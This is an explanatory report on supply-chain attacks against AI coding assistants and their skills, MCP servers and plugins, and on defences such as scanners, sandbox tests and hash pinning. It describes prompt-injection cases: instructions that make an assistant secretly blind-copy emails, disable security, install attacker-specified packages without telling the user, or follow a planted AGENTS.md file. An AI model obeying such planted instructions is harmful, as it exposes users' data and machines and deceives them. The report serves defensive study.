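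There is no matching figure for false alarms because human review of the flagged listings was unfinished. This gap is more serious, since the 5.4% could be considerably too high. The scanner belongs to Metano Labs, where most of the researchers work, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. Its prompts and scoring rules are secret, and the researchers have not released the scan reports. One publisher also accounts for 266 of the listings. The finding that capability is common and malice is rare is more trustworthy than either number, because it would hold even if both numbers were far off.

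Popularity did not reliably indicate whether a listing was malicious. On skillsmp, the share of listings with a threat signal was 5.8% in the band with the fewest stars, 7.4% in the middle band and 6.6% in the top band. On ClawHub, it fell from 4.6% in the least downloaded band to 2.0% in the most downloaded. The researchers consider this decline too weak to establish a trend, since only the lowest and highest bands clearly differ. The share of listings with risky capabilities rose slightly with popularity on both marketplaces, presumably because people prefer skills that do more.

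The marketplaces' different controls had no visible effect either. Skillsmp documents a scan at install time, yet 6.6% of its listings had a threat signal, compared with 3.6% on ClawHub. This doesn't show that scanning is useless, because the researchers sampled the two catalogues differently, and ClawHub's figure was 6.3% before they added more listings. Their data also can't separate the effect of a marketplace's rules from differences in what its authors publish.

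### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers were using ClawHub months before these scans. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) describes the first coordinated campaign of its type, which the OpenSourceMalware team documented in February 2026. The campaign used more than 30 malicious skills against users of Claude Code and OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can have access to the user's files and credentials.

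Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security firm Snyk then scanned every skill that ClawHub had ever hosted. They checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed that 76 were malicious, including some that stole credentials, installed backdoors or sent out the user's data. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also contained instructions meant to manipulate the assistant. Such instructions can persuade the assistant to run code that a person would reject. Other skills instructed the assistant to turn off the computer's security measures.

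The 76 are a minimum, because the researchers didn't have time to check everything that the scanner flagged. Fewer than 76 attackers made them, since one party used software to generate more than 40 skills on the same pattern, and the researchers counted a skill again if it reappeared under another name or author. Eight of the 76 were still available to install when the report came out on 5 February. Some of those eight followed patterns that Snyk or OpenSourceMalware had already reported, so public warnings had not been enough to get them removed.

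Even a user who read every file could have missed some attacks. About 2.9% of ClawHub's skills relied on outside content that could control the assistant, such as scripts or instructions fetched while the skill runs. Whoever controls that content can change it after the user has read the skill. Download counts were also unreliable, because attackers can inflate them. The researchers saw many malicious skills with significant download counts before ClawHub removed them.

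Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports a study by the security company ESET of 900,000 skills in public repositories. Over the first half of 2026, the number that ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to more than 25,000. The catalogues also grew, so these counts don't show that the share of bad skills increased.

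| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Malicious skills confirmed by a person | 76 (1.9%) |
| ESET, reported by Palmer | 900,000 | Skills blocked as malicious | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Skills a scanner rated malicious or suspicious | 338 (5.4%) |

These rates differ by a factor of more than ten, at least partly because the studies used different catalogues and definitions. None of the rates measures how many people were harmed, which depends partly on how many installed each malicious skill. A single widely installed skill could empty many accounts.

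### A well-known extension with a backdoor

On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, delivered tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Hall (2026) points out in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that editor extensions run with the permissions of the editor and its user, so a malicious one can immediately reach local files and source code.

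Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from 13 November, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, which supplied it with AI training and inference services. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy records of coding-assistant sessions. A few of those records contained credentials that let the attacker into some of Cursor's internal tools. The attacker found another credential there and used it to place the altered extension directly on the cache that served marketplace downloads. The marketplace's source catalogue, Open VSX, never contained the malicious version, so checking the extension there would not have revealed the change.

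The tampered copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received them. Some may have received them automatically, because Cursor updates extensions by default (Owen, 2026, *What the Cursor Claude Code extension backdoor means*). The extension tried to set up remote access to the user's machine. According to Cursor's *Security notice* from the day of the attack, this failed on most machines because the malicious code lacked administrator rights. The extension still sent details of the machine to the attacker, added the attacker's login key and installed scripts that kept running after the user removed the extension. The first notice named only version 2.1.313. Two weeks later, Cursor also named version 2.1.312, so anyone who had checked only for 2.1.313 could have wrongly concluded that their machine was safe.

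A user who checked the extension's name and publisher would have found what they expected, and the attacker never had to get a listing past a reviewer. A curated directory that served files from a compromised cache would have had the same problem, so we can learn little about open publication itself from this case. A user who trusts a publisher also has to trust every company that handles the file before it reaches them, and sometimes those companies' suppliers.

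### When the assistant does the installing

A coding assistant that can run commands can also install software by itself. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, from October 2026, describes how the company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing function-color, a package already known to be malicious. The agent was following a planted AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there. Files with this name contain written instructions for a project, which OpenAI's Codex reads when it starts and then follows.

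A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything, and it can choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems usually stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but they let an assistant read a text file freely. Forever Security put the customer's file on an isolated virtual machine, where Codex followed the file's instructions and ran the malicious package, and also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. The planted file makes the agent rewrite its own configuration, after which the agent can install malware or hand over its login token.

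The experiment shows that a website could deliver such a file, though the customer's copy may have arrived some other way. Forever Security, which sells protection against attacks like this, reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents are working as designed. This seems too pessimistic, since an assistant could ignore instruction files in a folder that websites can write to, or ask the user before following one.

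On open marketplaces, Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to an assistant's configuration. No other file in those skills refers to the script, so it never ran in the sandbox tests.

Relying on users to review packages can't work in the Forever Security case, because no person chose the package. An employer's allow-list of MCP servers wouldn't have helped much either, because function-color was an ordinary software package. Stopping it requires limiting what the assistant can install or run.

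### The case for open installation

Some tools don't belong in a public directory. A company that writes a server for its own payroll database will want its staff to connect to it without a review by Anthropic or OpenAI. None of the attacks described here counts against this use, because they came through strangers' listings, a compromised distributor and a planted file, while the payroll server comes from colleagues. An organisation can allow such private connectors and still block public marketplaces.

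The speed of publishing on an open marketplace is harder to defend, because it helps attackers as well as legitimate authors. Authors don't have to wait for review, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it infeasible to manually review all of the thousands of new skills. But a review queue of even a few days would have slowed down the party that published more than 40 malicious skills, and a reviewer might have noticed that they were nearly identical.

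Without a gatekeeper, small developers also avoid the business rules that curated directories mix in with their safety rules. Huxiu uses DeepSeek Harness to argue that open plugin systems help companies too. IT departments often reject an assistant because its sandbox doesn't meet their requirements, and an open plugin system lets them substitute their own sandbox and connect their own audit system. The article acknowledges that more open plugins mean higher costs for security review, compatibility testing and version control. A large company can pay for that work, but an individual who installs a skill at home usually can't.

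Whether curated directories reduce harm is still unclear. Pandey and colleagues compared two open marketplaces. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on another catalogue, skills.sh, but they compared these with everything on ClawHub and warn that this makes the two hard to compare. Neither study measures harm under curated and open models on equal terms. A fair test would match tools by function and popularity and count the users who suffered losses.

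Marketplaces could also add checks without becoming fully curated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest publishing most skills immediately and holding back those with critical findings until a person reviews them. Their critical-level detectors flagged none of the 100 popular skills and caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious ones. The 90–100% figure overstates the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers found those malicious skills by checking what the scanner had flagged. Pandey and colleagues would instead select skills for review based on dangerous combinations of capabilities, such as the 397 in their sample that could both reach credentials and contact outside addresses.

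Either approach would still require a lot of human work. The Snyk scan flagged 534 of 3,984 skills (13.4%) as critical, few enough for a small team to read. If the same rate held across the 900,000 skills that ESET examined, reviewers would have to read about 120,000.

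## Scanning and testing a tool before it is admitted

People can hardly read 120,000 skills by hand, so software has to narrow down what they look at. It can match patterns in the code, have a language model read the whole package, check the tool's dependencies and publisher, or run the tool and record what it does. Each method misses some problems, and even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious tools are rare.

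### Matching patterns in code

A pattern matcher compares the text of a tool's files with a list of rules. One rule might match a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it, and another might match code that reads settings with names like "token" or "password". The matcher runs quickly, uses little computing power, and outputs a list of matches, usually with a severity rating.

A pattern matcher can't tell what a piece of code is for. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) examined false alarms from Skill Scanner, a pattern matcher from Cisco. The scanner had flagged an ordinary Python function for preparing text searches as code injection, fake keys in test files as leaked credentials, and a routine clean-up command as destructive. Even if it had caught every skill the researchers confirmed as malicious, at most 1.1% of its alarms would have been correct.

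Pattern matchers also miss attacks written in plain English. In the confirmed malicious skills, 84.2% of the harmful elements were in SKILL.md, the instruction document, and only 8.5% were in scripts. One email skill included instructions to blind-copy an attacker on messages and not mention it to the user.

The open-source scanner mcp-sec-audit combines a pattern matcher with test runs. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) first tested the pattern matcher on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. It flagged both Python servers and none of the seven in JavaScript, which it doesn't support. On MCPTox, a benchmark of tool-poisoning attacks, it flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%). But it rated 92.3% of the samples low-risk and the rest medium, so a team that read only high-risk results would have admitted them all. Neither test included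 harmless servers, so neither gives a false-alarm rate.

### Having a language model read the package

A language model can read a tool's description, instructions and code together and judge whether they match. It outputs either a verdict with reasons or a list of suspected flaws. It can recognise a harmful instruction however the author phrases it, but reading every package in full takes more compute, and the model can miss a short malicious passage in pages of harmless documentation.

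*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) presents a detector called Locate-and-Judge that aims to solve both problems. It relies on attention, the numerical weight a language model gives to each piece of text while processing other pieces. The researchers reasoned that a planted instruction can only work if it attracts the model's attention.

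1. Software splits the skill into spans, such as headings, paragraphs and blocks of code.
2. A small language model reads the skill with a prompt that asks it to understand the instructions. The prompt doesn't ask whether they are malicious.
3. Each span s gets the score Σ Aᵢ, summed over its tokens (words or parts of words). Aᵢ is the average attention that token i receives from the end of the prompt, taken across the model's last four layers.
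4. A larger model reads the five highest-scoring spans with some surrounding text. The detector flags the skill if the model's rating of any span exceeds a fixed threshold.

Etteib and colleagues ran the scan on 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. The larger model cost about $34, compared with about $76 when the same model read every skill in full. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 skills that one or both of these scans had flagged. They judged 131 to be malicious, 80 to be offensive security tools and 27 to be false alarms, and could not classify the other 121.

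The reported precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 83%, counting only the 131 malicious skills and the 27 false alarms. Counting all the security tools and disputed cases as false alarms too would lower it to about 36%. The true figure depends on what a marketplace wants to exclude, but 83% is near the high end of the range.

Locate-and-Judge, which reads less text, also caught more of the 131 malicious skills: 109, compared with 81 for the full reading. Its advantage came from the 82 skills that disguised their purpose, of which it found 68 and the full reading found 37. The full reading was better at spotting short installation commands that the software hadn't separated into their own span. Nobody searched the unflagged skills, so both scans may have missed many more. The version used on the marketplaces caught only 11 of 21 planted attacks in a laboratory test, and it largely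 ignores attacks in a skill's scripts.

Zha and colleagues' scanner looks for exploitable mistakes in MCP servers. A language model proposes ways an attacker could misuse a tool, and ordinary software discards proposals that fail fixed checks. The scanner also works out which tools on a server could use one another's results, and searches for harmful chains of up to four tools. One chain it found combined a browser server's tools for opening a page, clicking and uploading a file, which could send a private file to an attacker's website.

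On the same 100 servers, analysts reproduced 83% of this scanner's reports, compared with 51% of those from a language model working alone and 19% from Semgrep, a general pattern matcher. They confirmed 19 chains and could not produce the harmful effect of any of them using only the last tool, so reviewing one tool at a time would probably have missed all 19.

The fixed checks cut the scanner's reports from 519 to 150, but they filtered out 44 of the 168 flaws that analysts confirmed when the checks were off. The scanner also doesn't look for chains that span two servers.

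### Checking dependencies and publishers

A dependency check compares the outside packages that a tool uses with databases of known vulnerabilities and malware, and reports any matches. It could have caught function-color, the known malicious package that a coding agent was directed to install through a planted file. It can't recognise new malware or check a version that the tool downloads later.

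SkillProbe, an auditing system for skills, checks dependencies in its first stage, where a single objection blocks a skill. In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,500 ClawHub skills, and more than 90% of the most popular ones failed. Such a strict rule may suit a bank choosing a few tools, but a marketplace that enforced it would lose most of the skills its users install.

A publisher check examines an account's identity, history and other listings for reasons to trust or distrust it. On ClawHub, there is often little such evidence. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that 99.8% of its 65,175 listings named an owner, but 78% had neither a star nor a comment. Reputable developers can also publish carelessly designed tools. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe a skill for controlling Roku devices from a well-known developer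 on the OpenClaw project. The skill could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram, which its author had not properly disclosed.

Publisher checks may be most useful for comparing listings. A single publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and all 85 shared 26 identical lines. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of malicious skills that shared attacker-controlled infrastructure, although their authors appeared unrelated. A scanner that examines each skill separately would miss these connections.

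### Running the tool with decoy credentials

Testers run the tool in an isolated environment, give it inputs and plant decoy credentials, which are fake keys that a legitimate tool has no reason to send anywhere. Monitoring software records the files the tool opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. A decoy key in the outgoing traffic is strong evidence of theft, whatever language the tool is written in and however well its code is disguised. But the record covers only what the tool did during the test.

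The test runs in mcp-sec-audit flagged all nine vulnerable servers, including the seven that its pattern matcher had missed. But the monitor was probably reacting to something the servers had in common rather than to their flaws. Five of them got exactly the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name.

SandScope uses planted values to look for a different problem, non-malicious servers that reveal secrets to the model. In *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the tester puts unique marker values in files, environment variables and tool inputs, and SandScope checks whether they appear in text that the model would read. Where possible, it runs the server as WebAssembly, a portable format for programs that can access only what their host allows. Other servers run as normal programs, and the tester has to provide a separate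 sandbox for them.

On 30 small test programs, SandScope caught 16 of 18 problems and raised no false alarms on the 12 harmless programs. Of 100 popular code repositories for real servers, only 35 completed a basic scan, mostly because the others failed to build or start. Tan and colleagues then tested those 35 more thoroughly, and 12 of the 33 that ran again passed a marker value to the model. Some of these cases were serious, such as a server that revealed an environment variable, while others were harmless, such as an error message that repeated the test input.

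### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues combined these methods on skills from two community marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp, in January 2026.

1. **Static triage.** A pattern matcher searched the scripts and instructions for 14 kinds of suspicious content, and a language model also read the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates (4.4%).
2. **Test runs.** Each candidate ran in its own container with fake API and SSH keys. The researchers tried several different inputs, with a limit of 60 seconds. At least one warning sign appeared in 762 candidates.
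3. **Human review.** Two researchers independently examined the code and the records of all 762, and confirmed 157 as malicious.

Most of the 605 skills the reviewers rejected were harmless tools with sensitive functions, such as credential managers and security testing programs. The marketplaces removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them.

The researchers report 99.6% precision for the pipeline, but on an easy test. The 150 malicious examples came from skills they had already confirmed as malicious, and the 150 harmless ones came from skills that had matched no suspicious pattern. The test left out the ambiguous skills that cause most false alarms in practice.

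The number of malicious skills that the pipeline missed is much less certain. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, code that acts only under conditions the test didn't create. They describe these as potential threats. If all such skills were malicious, the total would be about 4,000 instead of 157. The 94,093 skills that the first stage set aside could include more, since the researchers never measured how many threats that stage missed. When they picked harmless examples from this group, they replaced 12 because the reviewers disagreed about them.

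### When scanners disagree

ClawHub runs several scanners on its skills, and Koc and colleagues compared three of them on the latest versions of 67,453 skills. VirusTotal checks files with about 70 antivirus engines, and the second scanner is a pattern matcher. SkillSpector, from NVIDIA, uses a language model to assess what a skill's instructions could lead an assistant to do.

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills (52.8%), but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, no pair of scanners scored above 0.082.

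The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. ClawHub uses a language model to combine their results with other information, such as a skill's origin, and reach a final verdict. Of the 206 skills the model labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150, SkillSpector had flagged 14, and no scanner had flagged 50. Of the skills it labelled "suspicious", VirusTotal had flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%.

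A marketplace therefore can't simply count how many scanners flag a skill. If it reviewed every skill that any scanner flagged, its staff would have to read more than half the catalogue. If it acted only when all three scanners agreed, it would catch at most 14 of the 206. People had independently confirmed that some of the skills were malicious, but the researchers did not release those labels, and the verdicts in the comparison come from a language model. All six researchers work for NVIDIA or the OpenClaw Foundation. The comparison is good evidence that the scanners disagree, but it can't establish which of them is right.

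Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgment. Without seeing the scanners' results, two reviewers examined 180 ClawHub skills and decided which were concerning enough to need human review, a much broader category than malicious skills.

| Scanner | Share of alarms that were right | Share of concerning skills caught | Share of other skills correctly passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
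| Language model | 67% | 61% | 81% |
| Pattern matcher | 75% | 22% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 85% |

About 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged also needed review. The percentages apply to a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, so rates for the whole registry may differ. The scanners also appear precise partly because 69 of the 180 skills in the sample were concerning.

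### How rarity affects the alarms

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. These assumed error rates are better than any that Xiong and Zhang measured. The table applies them to a marketplace of 98,380 skills, first with the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, then with the 5.4% threat rate from Pandey and colleagues.

| | 157 malicious (0.16%) | 5.4% malicious |
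| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious skills caught | 141 | 4,781 |
| Malicious skills missed | 16 | 531 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 1,964 | 1,861 |
| Total alarms | 2,106 | 6,643 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 6.7% | 72% |

The scanner is equally good in both columns. In the first, there are so many harmless skills that the 2% flagged by mistake greatly outnumber the malicious ones. A reviewer would have to read about 15 flagged skills to find one that is malicious. If each takes 20 minutes, which is also an assumption, one person would need more than 17 working weeks to review all 2,106 flagged skills.

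If the scanner caught all 157 malicious skills, the share of correct alarms would rise only from 6.7% to 7.4%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the scanner would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.14% of harmless skills. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary tools, which a test on known attacks can't measure.

When malicious tools are this rare, an alarm alone shouldn't block a tool, because the scanner would refuse about 14 harmless tools for every malicious one. The alarm can instead queue the tool for a second check that works differently. Liu and colleagues used their test runs as the second check. Of the candidates from static triage, 3.7% were confirmed threats, but among those that also showed a warning sign when they ran, the share was 21%. The test runs cut the number of skills the reviewers had to read to about a fifth.

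Long runs of false alarms also make people careless. Koc and colleagues cite studies in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed scanner warnings. Hiding most of the alarms isn't a solution, because some of them are real.

Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. Pandey and colleagues counted suspicious skills and hacking tools as threats, while Liu and colleagues counted only skills that misbehaved within a minute. The rate also depends on where the tools come from. An employer who scans only products from established software firms probably faces a lower rate than an open marketplace does, so they should expect an even larger share of their alarms to be false.

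### What a clean result leaves open

A benign verdict means only that a scanner found no convincing sign of hostile intent, and the tool may still be able to do a lot of damage. Koc and colleagues found that 32.7% of the skills with a clean verdict also had a SkillSpector warning about risky capabilities. One of these skills uses the login token of an application the user is already signed in to, and copies meeting notes to the user's computer. Another handles health data and login tokens. Both got a risk score of 100 from SkillSpector, and the researchers considered both the clean verdicts and the warnings correct.

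Whoever approves such a skill has to decide separately whether the task justifies the access. A single pass-or-fail badge hides that decision.

A clean test run also can't show what code that never ran would do. SandScope avoids calling tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they delete, write, install or execute things. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves some of the most dangerous tools untested. In the more thorough tests by Tan and colleagues, 19 repositories had tools that appeared able to contact outside services, but SandScope detected network activity in only 5 of them. It also detected network activity in 4 whose descriptions didn't suggest any. Most of the tools that showed no network activity probably needed a real account or a different input.

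Malicious authors can hide code from a test. Liu and colleagues describe a skill that downloads its harmful part only if it has administrator rights, outside working hours, and on a machine whose name suggests it is in real use. Two other skills wait for a codeword. Some attacks store an instruction in one session and carry it out in a later one, so a single-session test can't reveal them. Testers can run a tool for longer, change the clock and rename the machine, but they still have to guess which conditions the author chose.

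## Making sure the tool that runs is the tool that was reviewed

A review covers a tool's files and web pages as they were on the day of the review. An assistant may run the tool months later, after someone has changed it. Attackers exploit this gap in a rug pull, but honest authors also change their tools often, usually for the better. Users and employers therefore need a way to notice changes and decide which ones need another review.

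### What can change after a review

The table lists seven things that can change, and what looks the same to a user who doesn't check.

| What changes | How it happens | What looks the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Package code | The author publishes a new version | The package's name |
| A dependency | Someone else updates a package that the tool downloads | The tool's own files |
| A linked web page | The page's owner rewrites it | The tool's files, including the link |
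| A tool description | The server sends new text | The server's name and address |
| A repository's owner | Someone takes over the account or its abandoned name | The repository's address |
| A domain | Someone else registers or redirects it | The address written in the tool's files |
| A remote server's code | The developer changes it on their own machines | The address and possibly every tool description |

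An early case involved postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. It let assistants send email through the Postmark service, although Postmark hadn't made it. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that the early versions had worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Reviewing any earlier version would not have revealed this change.

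Red Hat (2026) describes Claude Code plugins that install with no version pin or hash, so a user who repeats the installation gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. The user also approves only the installation, but in effect that approval covers everything the installed parts call. For example, a skill can invoke a command that calls a script that reaches an MCP server.

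The domains a tool refers to can change without anyone touching the tool. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found scams behind placeholder domains, which are addresses written in as examples. These domains appeared in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 skills. The redirects were cloaked so that only some visitors saw them, and Manifold observed them on macOS. A reviewer who opened the same link on another system might have seen nothing wrong.

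### Fixing the version

The simplest control is to request a particular version instead of the newest one. A company that had kept postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line in 1.0.16.

How much this proves depends on who can change what the version label refers to. npm doesn't let an author upload different code under an existing version number. In Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built on, a release usually has a tag, a label that points to a saved snapshot of the code called a commit. According to pipebreach, a tag prevents accidental changes but gives limited protection during an attack, because anyone who can write to the repository can move the tag to another commit.

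A version pin should also name the source. Some installers look in a skills registry first and fall back to a general package registry if they find nothing there. A stranger could publish a package in the general registry with the same name and version number as the reviewed tool.

### Comparing a cryptographic hash

A cryptographic hash function H turns files of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters, and changing a single letter in the files produces a completely different string. Checking that a tool hasn't changed since its review takes four steps.

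1. The reviewer computes h = H(f) for the reviewed files f and stores h where the tool's author can't change it.
2. The installer downloads a set of files f′ and computes H(f′).
3. If H(f′) = h, the installer continues. Otherwise it stops.
4. The assistant's application repeats the comparison before each launch, because files on a disk can also change.

Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match shows that the files are the ones the reviewer saw, regardless of which companies handled them on the way. This check could have caught the tampered Claude Code extension that Cursor's marketplace delivered in October 2026, if the hash had come from the clean copy in Open VSX. A hash published on the compromised cache would have been useless, because the attacker could have replaced it along with the file.

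Git gives each commit a hash that depends on the contents of all its files, and marketplaces often use this 40-character string as their pin. By default, Git computes it with SHA-1, an older function. In 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI created two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker could similarly prepare a harmless and a harmful version with the same hash, submit the harmless one for review, and then swap in the harmful one. Git now detects the known technique, but SHA-256 is the safer choice for a new system.

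A hash covers only the files that went into it. If a tool downloads a dependency when it starts, that code can change while the tool's own hash still matches. A lock file helps by recording the exact version and hash of every package the tool needs, including those packages' own dependencies. Among the skills with outside dependencies that Pandey and colleagues examined, very few fixed every version. Even a complete lock file doesn't cover a web page that the skill's instructions direct the assistant to read.

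A matching hash also doesn't show that the review was any good. If the reviewer missed a backdoor, every install of the pinned version will include it.

### Checking a publisher's signature

A publisher signs a file with a private key that only the publisher should have. The installer uses the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. Unlike a hash pin, the same public key can also verify future versions, since the publisher signs each release with the same private key. The user doesn't have to record anything new when an update arrives.

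A valid signature does not prove that a release is safe. If postmark-mcp's author had signed every release, the malicious version 1.0.16 would have had a valid signature too. Someone who steals the publisher's key can also sign malware, and an attacker can offer an old signed version with a known flaw unless the installer refuses to downgrade.

ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign called TrojanPony, which used copies of popular skills that included the genuine updater from Notepad++, a text editor. The updater had a valid signature, but it loaded a library from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious one, so a check of the updater alone would have passed. The security firm AIR counted 487 public repositories carrying the malware kit on 26 November, 413 of them copies made with GitHub's fork function. One malicious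 skill was still listed on skills.sh with passes from three security audits.

An installer should therefore verify every file in the package. It could also require the reviewer's signature on the hash of the approved version. That signature would show that somebody had approved this version, which the publisher's signature can't do. The reviewer would need a separate key, so that an attacker who steals the publisher's key can't also forge the approval.

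### Storing tool descriptions and asking again

With an MCP server, an application can also pin the text that the model reads. Take the weather tool again as an example.

1. When the user or an administrator approves the tool, the application puts its name, description, input schema and hints into a fixed order and stores a hash of the result.
2. Each time the server sends its list of tools, the application computes the hashes again, including when the list changes in the middle of a conversation.
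3. If a tool's hash matches, the model receives the description as usual.
4. If the hash differs or the tool is new, the application withholds the text from the model, shows a person what changed and asks for approval.

The application has to compare the tool's hash with the reviewed version's before the model sees any new text, because a planted instruction can take effect even if the model never calls the tool. The hash should cover the tool's description, hints and schema. Otherwise a server could, undetected, change a hint to mark a tool that deletes data as read-only, or add an input called "notes" whose description asks for the contents of a private file.

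This control stops the rug pull in which the weather tool gains an instruction to collect API keys. It also stops altered tools that keep a permitted name, which Metere's list of permitted tools would let through because it checks only names.

A hash of a remote tool's description can't show whether the code behind it has changed. The weather server's developer could start recording and selling users' locations, or a remote email tool could start sending blind copies to a stranger, and the description hashes would still match. The hash doesn't cover the tool's results either, since they are supposed to vary, so a compromised server can put instructions in them without changing the hash. Users can hash a local server's program as well as its descriptions, but they don't have a remote server's program to hash.

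Some processors can sign a statement identifying the software they have loaded, and a remote server could in principle send this statement to its users. Users would still need a reviewed copy of the software to compare with the statement, which wouldn't cover any other services the server passes data to.

Requests for approval also become tiresome. Correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash, just as planting an instruction does, and a person who sees ten harmless changes may approve the eleventh without reading it. Showing only the changed words makes the decision quicker, and in a company one administrator can decide for everybody. OpenAI's daily scan is also central, but a subtle change might pass its automated checks without anyone seeing it.

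### AIR's fake skill

Three findings that AIR published in 2026 show where these controls fail. AIR sells products that screen skills and plugins, so it benefits when customers worry that skills and plugins are unsafe.

On 22 June, AIR reported on a skill it had built, brand-landingpage, which helped users design a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR said the experiment took less than an hour to prepare. The skill contained no malicious code. Its instructions told the assistant to treat a linked documentation page as authoritative, install what the page specified and not give the user the details. AIR controlled the page's domain.

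Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that every skill scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the fake skill as safe. AIR put the skill in a popular marketplace, promoted it with an Instagram advertisement and then changed the content the skill linked to. By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The new content was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address. AIR's later claim that it had "seized control" of these agents better describes what it could have done than what it did.

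In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026), Johannes Hoppe, a developer and trainer, checked the story against what remained on GitHub. He found the skill's file still available there on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. It contained no malicious lines, and its documentation links led to a domain that had Stitch in its name but didn't belong to Google. This confirms how the skill worked, but AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000.

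Pinning the skill's hash would not have helped, because the skill's file never changed. Hoppe argues that scanners could not have caught the attack, and that anyone who didn't already know Google's address for Stitch had no chance of noticing it. Scanners could not have caught the malicious content, which did not exist when they ran, but they could flag any skill that takes installation instructions from an outside page. A reviewer could also have looked up the domain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues already include such links in their risk categories but rate them only medium severity, so a marketplace that held back only skills with critical findings would have let this one through.

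The safest remedy is to copy the documentation into the skill's folder, so the hash covers it. The copy will go out of date, which is a problem for a new product whose documentation changes every week. For such a product, a reviewer could instead require a link to the vendor's own domain and have the assistant ask before installing anything.

### Skills whose repositories changed hands

AIR's second finding, SkillJacking, concerned skills that people were already using. *Plugin4Shell*, AIR's report on its third finding, describes how 925 skills were hijacked through the takeover of their repositories, which affected 134,000 agents. These figures are also AIR's own.

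CraftedSignal (2026) explains that some marketplaces list only a skill's GitHub address and leave the files there. If the developer renames their GitHub account, the old name can become available. An attacker who registers it can recreate the repository at the old address and serve a different skill to everyone who follows the marketplace's link. A study that CraftedSignal summarises found 121 skills that relied on seven repositories left vulnerable by such renames.

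A working hash pin would stop this attack. The new owner can copy the old address but can't make different files match the recorded hash, so the installation would fail. A marketplace could also store its own copy of each reviewed skill, which would keep the skill available when its repository disappears. GitHub gives each account and repository a permanent number, so a catalogue could check that number instead of the name.

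### Plugin4Shell

Plugin marketplaces use hash pins, which record the hash of the reviewed commit that the assistant is supposed to install. On 17 September, AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the right commit but never checked that they had received it.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Git allows a branch, a movable label for a line of development, to have a name that looks like a commit hash. If a branch name matches the requested hash, Git uses the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make a request for the reviewed commit return different code, and the assistant would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, but an attacker could then divert it to different code before it wrote any files.

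*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin already on the victim's machine without the victim doing anything. The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, which AIR's second finding suggests is sometimes easy to get.

AIR built working exploits in May and informed the companies in June. The repair takes one line of code, which compares the installed commit with the pin and stops if they differ. This was the position on 21 September:

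| Assistant | Fix |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 |
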